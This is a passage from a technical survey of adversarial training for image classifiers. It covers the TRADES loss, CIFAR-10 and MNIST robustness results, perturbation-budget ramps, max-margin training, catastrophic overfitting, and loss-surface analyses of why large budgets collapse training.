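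Raghunathan and colleagues predict that the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with more data, and on CIFAR-10 they found that the gap in clean error between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images. Schmidt and colleagues' theory is about robust accuracy, which should keep rising with more data after clean accuracy has levelled off. Yang and colleagues expect no lasting conflict between robustness and accuracy, but they put as much hope in better architectures and training methods as in data.

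The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Adversarial training can help as a regulariser when data are very scarce, reduce accuracy with somewhat more data, and reduce it by less with still more. The disagreement is over whether the reduction eventually reaches zero as data increase, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few to answer that.

### TRADES and its coefficient

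Whatever the cause of the trade-off, someone training a network has to pick a point on it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied separate normalisation layers, designed the TRADES loss for this purpose in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. An attack succeeds either because the classifier was already wrong on the clean input, or because the input was on the correct side of the decision boundary but within reach of it:

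$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

TRADES has one term for each part:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction and $L$ is the cross-entropy. The boundary term compares the predictions for the perturbed and clean images, and doesn't use the correct label. Its attack differs slightly from ordinary PGD. The two predictions are identical at $x' = x$, so the gradient there is zero, and the attack first adds a little random noise to get a nonzero gradient.

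The coefficient $\beta$, which the paper writes as $1/\lambda$, multiplies a different term from the adversarial weight $w$. Dividing the mixed loss by $1-w$ gives $L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{w}{1-w}L_{\text{adv}}$, so $\beta = 1$ gives its term the same relative weight as $w = 0.5$, and $\beta = 6$ the same as $w = 0.86$. But if the network gives the same wrong output for an image and its perturbed copy, the adversarial part of the mixed loss is large, while the boundary term is zero. The mixed loss still depends on the labels at $w = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, the only term that uses labels matters less, and a constant classifier compares increasingly well with other classifiers because its boundary term is always zero.

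Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which a constant classifier is the most robust. Points lie on a line, and the label alternates between stretches of length $\epsilon$. The perfect clean classifier errs on every attacked point, because the attack can always move the point into a stretch with the opposite label. A constant classifier errs on half the points with or without an attack. Even a mixed objective that counts errors is therefore lower for the constant classifier once $w$, the weight on attacked points, exceeds 0.5.

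On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with a range of coefficients at a budget of 0.031 and tested it with 20-step PGD:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more than 6 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 2 to 5 adds only about 0.7. On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same range of coefficients raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

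The curve also depends on the loss. In a wide residual network, TRADES with $\beta = 1$ reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues' version of Kurakin and colleagues' mixed loss reached 85.3% and 45.9%. The mixed loss did worse on both, so at least some of its drop in accuracy came from the training method and was avoidable on these images. With $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% and 56.6%. Raising the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the robust figure by only 0.2 points.

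### How far the trade-off has moved

Since then, clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together. The table lists networks tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Method from 2021 | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Same method | 88.7% | 66.1% |
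| WideResNet-70-16 | Method from 2023, 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | With MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The figures for 2021 come from *Auto-ART* (2026), which lists RobustBench entries from a March 2026 snapshot. They give the clearest estimate of the effect of network size. With the same method, the larger network scored 1.2 points higher on clean accuracy and 2.7 points higher on robust accuracy.

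The 2023 result comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, which used images generated by a diffusion model. It appears in an earlier copy of the leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. Clean accuracy was 4.5 points higher and robust accuracy 4.6 points higher than for the 2021 network of the same size. The generated images probably account for much of this gain, but other parts of the training may also have changed and contributed to it.

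The last row, from *VanillaBench*, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, but its network may not be the most robust. It uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under a stronger attack. The network it was built from has 42.66%, so the apparent improvement disappeared. For CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's top entry, at 73.71%, is a safer choice for the record.

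On ImageNet at 4/255, the best accuracy under AutoAttack in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. This is also a MeanSparse network, so the same caution applies to its robust accuracy.

Some recent gains come from the training method alone. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean and robust accuracy than standard PGD training on the same architectures, averaged over three runs.

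The joint rise in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fits the finite-data explanation better than the idea that Mądry and colleagues' network, at 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, was already near an unavoidable limit. But some smaller loss of clean accuracy could still be unavoidable, and robust networks haven't caught up with ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* matched 41 robust CIFAR-10 models to ordinary networks of the same architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by at least 2.2 points and by 7.9 points on average. One robust ImageNet model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points, but the ImageNet baselines for standard architectures come from older training recipes, so better training could explain such a small lead.

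## Rescuing CIFAR-10 training at a budget of 24/255

At large perturbation budgets, PGD training can fail, leaving a network that predicts the same class for almost every image. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reports this failure on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. The same training with a gradually rising budget produced a usable classifier, though not one that was robust at 24/255.

### Fixed and ramped training compared

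Ding and colleagues trained wide residual networks with 10-step PGD for 50,000 steps, or about 142 epochs. For each of eight target budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, they trained one network at the fixed budget and another with a budget that rose linearly from zero to the target over the first 50 epochs. The ramp ended shortly before the first learning-rate cut, which came at about epoch 57.

Their test was strict for its time. They attacked each network with 100-step PGD from ten random starts and with perturbations computed on 31 other networks. An image counted as robust only if every attack failed.

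| Target budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Fixed | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 46.5% |
| | Ramped | 85.6% | 46.2% | 12.2% | 46.2% |
| 16/255 | Fixed | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| | Ramped | 70.7% | 47.0% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| 20/255 | Fixed | 61.1% | 43.1% | 24.6% | 15.7% |
| | Ramped | 65.8% | 44.4% | 22.5% | 13.8% |
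| 24/255 | Fixed | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| | Ramped | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| 32/255 | Fixed | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| | Ramped | 38.8% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 6.9% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a constant classifier scores exactly 10% with or without an attack. The networks trained at a fixed 28/255 and 32/255 scored exactly that, and the one trained at 24/255 came very close. The ramp made almost no difference at 8/255. At 16/255 it raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowered robust accuracy at the target by 1.0 points. With one run per setting, differences this small could be due to chance.

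Ding and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the largest average margin on 5,000 held-out images, rather than automatically using the last one. The fixed run at 24/255 therefore seems never to have produced a good network, even briefly. The same selection could hide a late collapse in the ramped run, or pick a checkpoint from before the budget reached its target. The latter is unlikely, because the ramped networks' clean accuracy keeps falling as the target rises, which suggests that they trained at or near their full budgets.

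### What the ramp rescued

Ramping the budget produced a classifier that works on clean images and under smaller attacks, but its 9.7% robust accuracy at 24/255 is no better than the collapsed network's.

The network isn't a good choice for smaller budgets either. Training at 8/255 gives 27 points more clean accuracy and 5 points more robust accuracy at 8/255. The closest match is the network trained at a fixed 20/255, which did slightly better on clean images and at 8/255 and 16/255. The two may perform similarly partly because their average training budgets were close, since a 50-epoch ramp in a 142-epoch run averages 19.8/255. Someone whose training collapsed at 24/255 could have got a similar result by lowering the budget to 20/255.

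The ramp did not raise robust accuracy at the target budget for any of the eight targets. For targets from 12/255 to 20/255, it slightly lowered robust accuracy at the target and raised clean accuracy, as a slightly smaller fixed budget would.

The network trained with a ramp to 32/255 had the best robust accuracy at 24/255, but it scored only 12.9%, a little above chance, and its clean accuracy was 38.8%. Even this small gain over chance is doubtful. PGD on the network itself left 18.1% of images correctly classified, and perturbations from other networks removed another 5 points, so a better attack might remove the rest.

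### The margin argument

Ding and colleagues tried the ramp because of an argument about margins, where an image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. Their loss on an image is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so it is negative when the prediction is right and zero at the boundary.

Suppose that an image has only one pixel and that the attacker can only increase it. Let $\delta$ be the size of the increase in units of 1/255, and let the loss be $\delta - 6$. The prediction changes at $\delta = 6$, so the margin is 6. A training step then lowers the loss at the training budget. The effect on the margin depends on how the rest of the curve moves, as these invented examples show:

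| Training budget | Loss at that budget | Loss curve after the step | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 → 4 | $\delta - 8$ | 8 |
| 12 | 6 → 4 | $0.5\delta - 2$ | 4 |
| 6 | 0 → −1 | $\delta - 7$ | 7 |
| 3 | −3 → −4 | $2\delta - 10$ | 5 |

With a budget of 12, both steps lower the training loss by the same amount, but one widens the margin and the other narrows it. The only guarantee is that the distance at which the loss reaches 6, its old value at the budget, will grow. This distance is an upper bound on the margin because a rising loss passes zero before it reaches 6. In the second row, the upper bound grows from 12 to 16 while the margin shrinks from 6 to 4.

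When the perturbation budget equals the margin, the margin has to grow, because the loss at the old boundary is now negative and so the boundary must have moved outwards.

With a budget of 3, the guarantee applies to the distance at which the loss reaches −3. This distance is a lower bound on the margin. In the last row it grows from 3 to 3.5, but the margin falls from 6 to 5. So when the budget is below the margin, the step can still shrink the margin, but not below the budget.

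Ding and colleagues prove the general version for perturbations of many pixels, assuming that the step lowers the worst loss on the image. They argue that it also holds approximately for cross-entropy. Margins are close to zero early in training, so a large fixed budget starts far above them and offers no useful guarantee. A ramp starts at zero and is meant to keep the budget below the margins as they grow.

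This explains why a large budget might fail, but not why training failed at 24/255 and succeeded at 20/255. Even 8/255 is much larger than the margins of an untrained network, but training at 8/255 works without a ramp.

The ramp also didn't keep the budget below the margins for long. The network trained with a ramp to 24/255 classified only 49% of test images correctly under attack at 4/255, so about half of them had margins below 4/255 (counting a misclassified image as having a margin of zero). Training images may have had wider margins, but probably not above 24/255 for most of them. The run still produced a usable network despite spending about 90 epochs at the full budget. If the margin argument is right, it must apply mainly to the first part of training. Liu and colleagues, whose explanation is based on the shape of the loss surface, also place the problem there.

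### A separate budget for each image

A ramp gives every image the same budget, although some images have much wider margins than others. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, the main method in Ding and colleagues' paper, sets the budget separately for each image. It is designed to widen the margin of every correctly classified image up to a limit $d_{\max}$.

The method stores a budget for each training image and updates it whenever the image comes up:

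1. If the network misclassifies the clean image, train on the clean image alone.
2. Otherwise, run PGD at the stored budget to find a direction of attack.
3. Search along that direction for the point where the prediction changes. If PGD has already fooled the network, search closer to the image; if not, search further out.
4. Store the distance to that point as the image's new budget.
5. If the distance is below $d_{\max}$, train on the perturbed image at that point.

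For example, an image might have a stored budget of 5/255. If PGD at that budget fails to fool the network and the search finds the boundary at 6.2/255, the network trains on the image perturbed by 6.2/255, and the next attack on it starts with that budget. Each image's budget rises only as fast as its margin and can also fall. Lowering the loss is guaranteed to widen the margin only when the network trains at the boundary, and PGD's estimate of the nearest boundary point is approximate.

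Training on boundary images alone caused a new problem. The loss became very flat around each image, which made it harder for PGD to find the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore added a clean loss with a weight of one third. With $\delta^*$ as the perturbation that reaches the boundary, the full loss on an image is

$$\begin{cases} L(x) & \text{if the clean image is misclassified,} \\ \tfrac{1}{3}L(x) + \tfrac{2}{3}L(x+\delta^*) & \text{if it is correct and its margin is below } d_{\max}, \\ \tfrac{1}{3}L(x) & \text{if its margin is } d_{\max} \text{ or more.} \end{cases}$$

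The clean term lowers the loss at the image, so the loss slopes upwards from the image to the boundary and gives PGD a clearer direction to follow. Ding and colleagues tried clean weights of one third, one half and two thirds, and one third worked best.

One sign that the clean loss helped PGD is that PGD on the network itself came much closer to the full set of attacks, which also included perturbations from other networks. Adding those perturbations lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 53.7% to 46.3% without the clean loss, but only from 50.2% to 47.2% with it.

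The table compares both versions, each with a limit of 32/255, to other training methods under the full set of attacks. The TRADES network is the one its developers published.

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | At 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Ramp to 32/255 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 12.9% |
| MMA without clean loss | 86.1% | 46.3% | 16.0% | 2.9% |
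| MMA with clean loss | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

Adding a clean loss lowered clean accuracy and raised robustness, the opposite of what one would expect from mixed training. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the stronger training attack, which they say shifted the emphasis towards robustness. In a second pair of runs, accuracy at 16/255 also rose, from 16.1% to 18.2%, but accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.1% to 46.0%. The clean loss seems to help mainly at larger budgets.

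Clean images played a different role in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments, where adding them made it harder for PGD to increase the loss. The two kinds of training differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters. One possibility is that MMA perturbs each image only as far as the decision boundary, so the perturbed images stay fairly easy to classify.

A limit of 32/255 did not seriously reduce the MMA network's clean accuracy, while training with a ramp to 32/255 cut clean accuracy to 38.8%. Whatever the limit, MMA never trains an image at a budget much above 3/255 if its margin stays at 3/255. MMA training avoids the collapse by not imposing the large budget on images whose margins stay well below it, but the resulting network is not robust at 24/255 either.

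Ding and colleagues also tracked the margins of 500 training images, this time limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length. After training with a fixed limit of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. They conclude that fixed-budget training neglects hard images. Misclassification may explain much of the difference, since the two networks misclassified about 35% and 18% of clean test images, respectively.

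### MNIST, and a conflicting result on CIFAR-10

On MNIST, the ramp did produce robustness at large budgets. Training at a fixed 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale gave a constant classifier with 11.35% accuracy, the share of 1s in the test set. With a ramp to 0.45, the network had 98.9% clean accuracy and 87.3% robust accuracy at 0.4, the largest budget tested. MMA training did no better. MNIST probably differs from CIFAR-10 because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Even a change of 0.4 leaves most of them on the correct side of mid-grey, so a robust solution existed and the ramp helped training find it.

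Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found the same on MNIST. Training from a random start failed to lower the loss at budgets above about 0.35, and changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, initial weights or PGD settings made little difference. Raising the budget by 0.01 per epoch up to 0.4 gave 98% clean accuracy and 91% robust accuracy at that final budget.

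Shaeiri and colleagues tried several ramps on CIFAR-10, including linear and exponential ones, and none gave a satisfactory network. They report only that the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted, and give no figures. The apparent contradiction with Ding and colleagues' result may come from the two groups using different standards. A network with 9.7% robust accuracy at its target budget would also count as a failure by Shaeiri and colleagues' description. Shaeiri and colleagues also used a different network, a ResNet-50, and published too little detail about their schedules to show whether those mattered.

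What did work for them on CIFAR-10 was a ramp with a single jump. They took a network that had finished training at 8/255 and trained it for five more epochs at a larger budget. Robust accuracy here is under 200-step PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | At 8/255 | At 16/255 | At 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

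Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work, so the first phase has to provide some robustness, not just accurate features. This supports the idea that the collapse depends on the weights from which large-budget training starts. The five epochs at 16/255 are weaker evidence of a rescue, because Ding and colleagues' network could train at a fixed 16/255 from the beginning.

The 16% accuracy at 32/255 is above chance, but the attack may have been too weak. Shaeiri and colleagues considered stronger attacks unnecessary on CIFAR-10 because accuracy was already low. Ding and colleagues also trained a network with a rising budget, and its accuracy at 32/255 fell from 12.7% under PGD alone to 6.9% when they added perturbations from other networks.

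Shaeiri and colleagues' MNIST results show that PGD can overstate a network's robustness at very large budgets. A network trained up to a budget of 0.5 kept 80% accuracy under the PGD attack used in training, although that budget is enough to turn every image grey. PGD with 1,000 smaller steps lowered its accuracy to 30%, and an attack that followed the gradient instead of its sign lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The network trained up to a budget of 0.4 lost no significant accuracy under the same attacks.

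### When the budget can change what an image shows

CIFAR-10 images have a less obvious limit of the same kind. If all the values in an image lie within 48 levels of each other, a budget of 24/255 is enough to turn it into a uniform grey square. High-contrast images keep their outlines at the same budget. Training still uses the original label for both kinds of image.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) addresses this problem at 16/255. It relates an image's contrast to whether an attack within the budget can change the label a person would give the image, and uses this relation to design fairer tests at large budgets. Its training method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, is meant to account for these label changes; the "oracle" is the human judgement. The paper reports higher robustness than TRADES and standard PGD training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at 16/255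 and 8/255.

So some of the missing robustness at 24/255 may be impossible to get, even with a better schedule, but it is unclear how much. Yang and colleagues measured a separation of at least 54 levels between CIFAR-10 classes, but this does not settle the question, because two images can differ by that much in one pixel value and still look alike.

### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

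Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in one-step training, can also be called a "collapse", but its symptoms and remedies are different.

An attack can't change a constant classifier's output, so its clean and robust accuracy both stay at chance. After catastrophic overfitting, a network may still classify clean images well, but its accuracy under a many-step attack falls close to zero, far below chance. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an 18-layer residual network at a budget of 8/255. PathMNIST is a set of medical images in nine classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All four methods train with one-step attacks.

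| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM and AAER both aim to prevent catastrophic overfitting. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the gradient step, and AAER penalises perturbed images that have a lower loss than the originals. Both failed on PathMNIST with the best settings from earlier work, although their clean accuracies were still 75% and 81%. Clean accuracy can also fall, as it did with plain FGSM training, though Teymourian and colleagues describe it as generally unaffected. Robust accuracy well below chance is therefore a more reliable sign of catastrophic overfitting than clean accuracy.

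The two failures also differ in timing. Ding and colleagues' fixed run at 24/255 apparently never learned to classify images, whereas catastrophic overfitting happens in a network that is already fairly robust, often within a single epoch. In one CIFAR-10 run by Teymourian and colleagues, accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD began to diverge at around batch 3,825. About 50 batches earlier, the gradients before and after the attack step had begun to point in different directions, a sign that the loss was becoming strongly curved.

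Like Kim and colleagues, they blame the fixed size of the attack step. Their method, SORA, estimates the curvature of the loss from gradients that training already computes and uses it to limit the step size. It then draws a random step below that limit for each pixel value. On PathMNIST, removing the curvature-based limit cut accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2% and raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 89.9%.

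More attack steps usually prevent catastrophic overfitting, but they don't help with the collapse at 24/255, which happened under 10-step PGD. Ramping up the budget can get large-budget PGD training past its difficult start, but in one-step training it would probably only delay catastrophic overfitting, because the run still ends with single steps of a fixed, full size.

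## How a large budget changes the loss surface

For a fixed training set, the training loss depends only on the network's parameters, and gradient descent moves downhill on the surface this function forms. Adversarial training uses a different surface, because the loss at each setting of the parameters is the highest that perturbations within the budget can produce. Liu and colleagues studied how this surface changes as the budget grows, and tested the budget ramp as a remedy.

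### A model with one parameter

Their smallest example has one training input, $x = 1$, and one parameter $\theta$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$, so the model is right when $\theta$ is negative. At $\theta = 0$ it gives every input the same score, which makes it a constant classifier. An attacker who can move the input by $\epsilon$ moves it up when $\theta$ is positive and down when $\theta$ is negative, so the worst-case loss is

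$$\log\left(1 + e^{\theta + \epsilon|\theta|}\right).$$

This function has slope $(1-\epsilon)/2$ just to the left of zero and $(1+\epsilon)/2$ just to the right. The loss at zero is 0.693 for every budget.

| Budget | Slope left of zero | Slope right of zero | Loss at $\theta = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.313 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.513 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.798 |

At a budget of 0.6, the surface has a kink at $\theta = 0$, where the worst input jumps from 0.4 to 1.6 and the slope jumps with it. Gradient descent still reaches the correct side, but the slope as it leaves zero is 0.2 instead of 0.5, so early progress is 2.5 times slower.

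At a budget of 1.2, the loss rises in both directions from the constant classifier, so the constant classifier is the minimum. The attacker can change an input of 1 to −0.2, and no value of $\theta$ classifies both inputs correctly. Gradient descent is therefore working as it should when it ends at the constant classifier.

### When a constant classifier is the best linear model

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Beyond some budget, setting all the weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss. Their formula for this budget depends on the weights, but a shorter argument gives a budget that doesn't. Suppose the budget is large enough for the attacker to set every pixel of every image to zero. A linear classifier without offsets gives all $K$ classes the same score on the blank image, so its worst-case loss is at least $\log K$ whatever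 its weights are, and zero weights achieve exactly $\log K$.

With two classes, the slopes at zero give the exact threshold. Let $m$ be the average of $yx$ over the training set, with labels $y = \pm 1$. Moving the weights away from zero in a direction $v$ changes the loss at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\epsilon\|v\|_1 - v^\top m\right).$$

No direction lowers the loss once $\epsilon$ reaches the largest absolute entry of $m$. If the two classes are equally common, this threshold is half the largest single-pixel difference between their average images.

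A linear model becomes constant only when the budget is too large for any linear classifier to resist the attack on every training image. Its loss is also convex, so it has no poor local minima, and raising the budget gradually couldn't change the best loss that training can reach.

The MNIST failures at large budgets were different because a much better solution existed. Ding and colleagues trained a robust network by raising the budget gradually, whereas training at a fixed budget gave a constant classifier. The linear theorem can't explain this, and Liu and colleagues say it does not extend to deep networks. But it does suggest where training might get stuck, because networks usually start with small weights, close to a constant classifier.

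### How far the gradient can jump

For deep networks, Liu and colleagues assume that the parameter gradient changes at a limited rate. Let $L_{\theta\theta}$ be the limit for changes in the parameters and $L_{\theta x}$ the limit for changes in the image. They then limit how much the gradient of the worst-case loss $\mathcal{L}_\epsilon$ can differ between two parameter settings a distance $r$ apart:

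$$\text{difference in gradient} \le r L_{\theta\theta} + 2\epsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The term $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ remains even when $r$ is almost zero. A tiny change in the weights can make the gradient jump by moving the worst perturbation from one side of the box to the other, a distance of $2\epsilon$. In the one-parameter model, $L_{\theta x}$ is 1/2 at $\theta = 0$, so the bound on the jump is $\epsilon$, which is exactly the difference between the slopes in the table.

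Most image classifiers break these assumptions because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so the parameter gradient can jump when the weights or the image change, even without an attack. Liu and colleagues add constants for the size of those jumps. The bound still grows with the budget, but it no longer guarantees a smooth surface when the budget is zero.

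The inequality is only an upper limit, as Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, so it allows jumps in the gradient but doesn't prove that they happen. If the worst perturbation moves at a rate of at most $C$ as the weights change, the gradient has no jumps and changes at a rate of at most $L_{\theta\theta} + C L_{\theta x}$.

Whether this condition holds depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. For a linear classifier under a Euclidean limit, the worst perturbation is parallel to the weight vector and turns smoothly with it, so the condition fails only where all weights are zero. Under an l-infinity limit, the worst perturbation is at a corner of the box of allowed perturbations, and it jumps by $2\epsilon$ in a pixel whenever that pixel's weight changes sign. Between sign changes it stays fixed, and the smoothness bound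 is the same as for clean training.

For deep networks, Kanai and colleagues show that the loss is locally smooth when the worst perturbation is a well-defined peak strictly inside the box, but they have no such result for l-infinity perturbations at the edge of the box. The attack may also switch between separate peaks of the loss as the weights change. Their correction therefore narrows the claim about jumps but does not refute it.

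They also tested whether smoothing the loss surface helps. EntropySGD, an optimiser that averages over nearby parameter settings, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2% for ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.3% for a wide residual network. On SVHN, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.1% to 59.1%. The gains are consistent with the theory, but EntropySGD also reduced overfitting, which alone could explain them.

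### What jumps do to convergence

On a smooth loss, stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size eventually reaches gradients close to zero. With a perturbation budget, the argument of Liu and colleagues gives only a limit on how often large gradients occur in a long run:

$$P\left(\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_\epsilon\| > \gamma\epsilon L_{\theta x}\right) \le \frac{4}{(\gamma-2)^2}, \qquad \gamma > 2 .$$

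(The published denominator is $\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 4$, but rearranging the last step of the proof gives the one above.) Gradients more than ten times $\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ can therefore occur in at most about 6% of steps. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradients do not vanish. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) repeats this conclusion and extends the smoothness analysis to sparse attacks. But this bound is also an upper limit, so although it no longer guarantees convergence, it does not prove that large gradients persist.

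A more recent proof shows that kinks can harm training, at least in extreme cases. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies linear logistic regression trained by full-batch gradient descent. In ordinary training on separable data, a large step size can make the loss bounce at first, but after some point it never rises again. Feng and Paudice construct datasets on which, under an l-infinity attack, the loss keeps rising from time to time, however long training runs.

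The construction uses one strong feature and a huge number of features smaller than the budget. The best weight for each small feature is zero, but gradient descent keeps overshooting it. The attack adds a penalty of $\epsilon|w_i|$ to the score. The gradient of this penalty pushes a positive weight below zero at one step and back up at the next. Each overshoot raises the loss only slightly, but together they can outweigh the progress on the strong feature. For any sufficiently long run, there is a dataset on which no constant step size gets the loss below a fixed level by the end.

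The construction is very different from any image dataset. For a run of 100 steps, it requires a training example with 1.6 billion small features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. On any single dataset that a linear model can classify robustly, the loss still eventually approaches zero.

### Small gradients early, large gradients late

Liu and colleagues measured the gradients of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 during the first and last 2,000 updates of training. At the start, larger budgets gave smaller gradients. The parameters stayed closer to their initial values, and the error on perturbed training images fell more slowly. By the end, gradients instead grew with the budget, from almost zero in ordinary training. LeNet, a small convolutional network, showed the same pattern on MNIST.

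The early measurements fit the one-parameter model, in which a larger budget flattens the path away from the constant classifier. The cause of the large gradients at the end of training is less clear, because a network trained at a large budget still misclassifies many perturbed training images. Those images would produce large gradients that vary from batch to batch even if the loss surface were perfectly smooth.

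ReLU networks can also get stuck in a state that gradient descent cannot undo. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training tends to produce dead units because an output that is always zero can't change under attack. If every unit in a layer dies, no information about the image passes through it. The layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning, and the layers after it can only adjust a constant output. Liu and colleagues say this usually happens in narrow networks at large budgets.

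A dead layer is a less likely explanation for the collapse that Ding and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 24/255, because they used wide residual networks, in which shortcut connections can carry information past a dead layer.

### Are the minima sharper?

The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Its largest eigenvalue, often called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Liu and colleagues computed the top 20 eigenvalues for trained networks and found that they rose with the budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest budget they tested on CIFAR-10 was 8/255, well below the budgets at which training collapses.

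For logistic regression they prove part of this, with the size of the weights held fixed. An image with score $s$ in favour of its correct class contributes curvature in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{s-\epsilon}}{(1+e^{s-\epsilon})^2}.$$

The curvature of the logistic loss grows with the budget as long as the image stays correctly classified under attack, because the attack moves the image towards the decision boundary, where the curvature is highest. For an image with a clean margin of $s = 2$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.105 without an attack and 0.197 at $\epsilon = 1$.

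They also checked whether perturbations change more where the loss surface curves sharply. They moved a trained network's parameters a short way in two opposite directions, attacked both versions using the same images, and compared the perturbations. The two sets of perturbations were very similar along a random line but differed much more along the most sharply curved direction, where the error under attack also rose steeply. This fits the idea that abrupt changes in the attack make the surface rough, but it doesn't establish the cause. The network also changes most in that direction, so its worst perturbations would differ even if they varied smoothly with the parameters.

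Feng and Paudice found nearly the opposite for sharpness when they trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a residual network and a vision transformer. In ordinary training, sharpness generally rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovered there. (When curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, each gradient step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.) In adversarial training, sharpness rose at first but then drifted down to well below $2/\eta$. Small random perturbations didn't cause this decline, so it appears to depend on the attack.

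Feng and Paudice computed each gradient on the full dataset and minimised squared error, whereas Liu and colleagues used small batches and cross-entropy. The choice of loss function probably matters a lot, because cross-entropy becomes very flat once a network is confident about its training images, and a network becomes confident far more easily without an attack. Some of the extra sharpness that Liu and colleagues found at larger budgets may therefore reflect a worse fit to the training images.

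Both groups also calculate the Hessian with the perturbed images held fixed, as is standard, which misses the kinks. In the one-parameter model at a budget of 0.6, the curvature at zero is 0.04 if the input is fixed at 0.4 and 0.64 if it is fixed at 1.6, compared with 0.25 for the clean loss. Measured from the left, the surface looks flatter than the clean one, even though the slope jumps by 0.6 there. Sharpness measured this way, whether low or high, therefore doesn't indicate whether the gradient has large jumps.

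Liu and colleagues also compared the larger shape of the surface by looking at paths between separately trained networks. After ordinary training, a curved low-loss path usually connects two such networks. At larger budgets, the paths they found passed through regions of higher loss. If such barriers separate good solutions from bad ones, early training could determine which the network reaches, and raising the budget gradually makes early training easier.

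### The ramp on MNIST

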